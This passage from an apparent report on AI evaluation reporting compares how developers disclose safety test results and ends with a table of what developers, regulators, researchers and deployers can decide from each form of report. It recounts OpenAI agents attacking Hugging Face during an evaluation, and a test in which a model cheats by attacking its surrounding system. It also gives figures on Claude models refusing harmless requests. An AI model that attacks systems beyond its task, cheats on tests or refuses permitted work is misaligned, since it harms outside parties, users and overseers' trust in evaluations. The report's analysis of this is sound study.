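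During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing, and by building a new test in which a model stuck on a very hard exercise could cheat by attacking the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI states that it did not build training environments to target this test, and that its training penalised cheating across other tasks. The incident and the test results therefore don't show which change to the model removed the behaviour.

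Anthropic's cards show a similar mixture. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports the two kinds of refusal error separately, as Reynolds recommends. The model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that rise would have lowered the combined pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Anthropic also named the subjects where most of the unnecessary refusals occurred, including chemical weapons and cybersecurity, so readers could see where a repair might be needed.

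Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, opens by stating its conclusions in words, including that the model has "no new concerning alignment properties". A busy deployer may find this more helpful than a table, but has to trust the company's judgment.

### What each reader can decide

The table assumes that the tests are realistic enough for the decision and that someone has checked the judge. The developer already has the full log, so the developer column shows what it could decide from each form of report alone.

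| Form of report | Developer | Regulator | Outside researcher | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pass rate | Whether to investigate a change between versions | Whether the system meets a threshold set in advance | Which surprising claims to check | Which systems to shortlist |
| Rates by category and type of error, with counts | Which area to investigate first | Whether some users or uses face much higher risk | Whether the ranking depends on the mix of cases | How many failures to expect among its own users |
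| Counts by severity | Which failures can't wait | Whether to demand a safeguard before release | Whether other reasonable weights change the order | Which features to restrict |
| Sample transcripts | What kind of repair might work | Whether the severity labels look reasonable | Which possible causes to test | Whether the failures resemble its own use |
| Verdicts for each case, without the text | Whether a repair fixed some cases and broke others | Whether a claimed improvement is more than chance | Which items behave oddly across models | Whether an update made any category less reliable |
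| Full cases, open or restricted | Which failures may share a fault, and which to repair | Whether the developer's claims survive an audit | Whether the judge, answer key and groups are right | Whether the system handles cases like its own |
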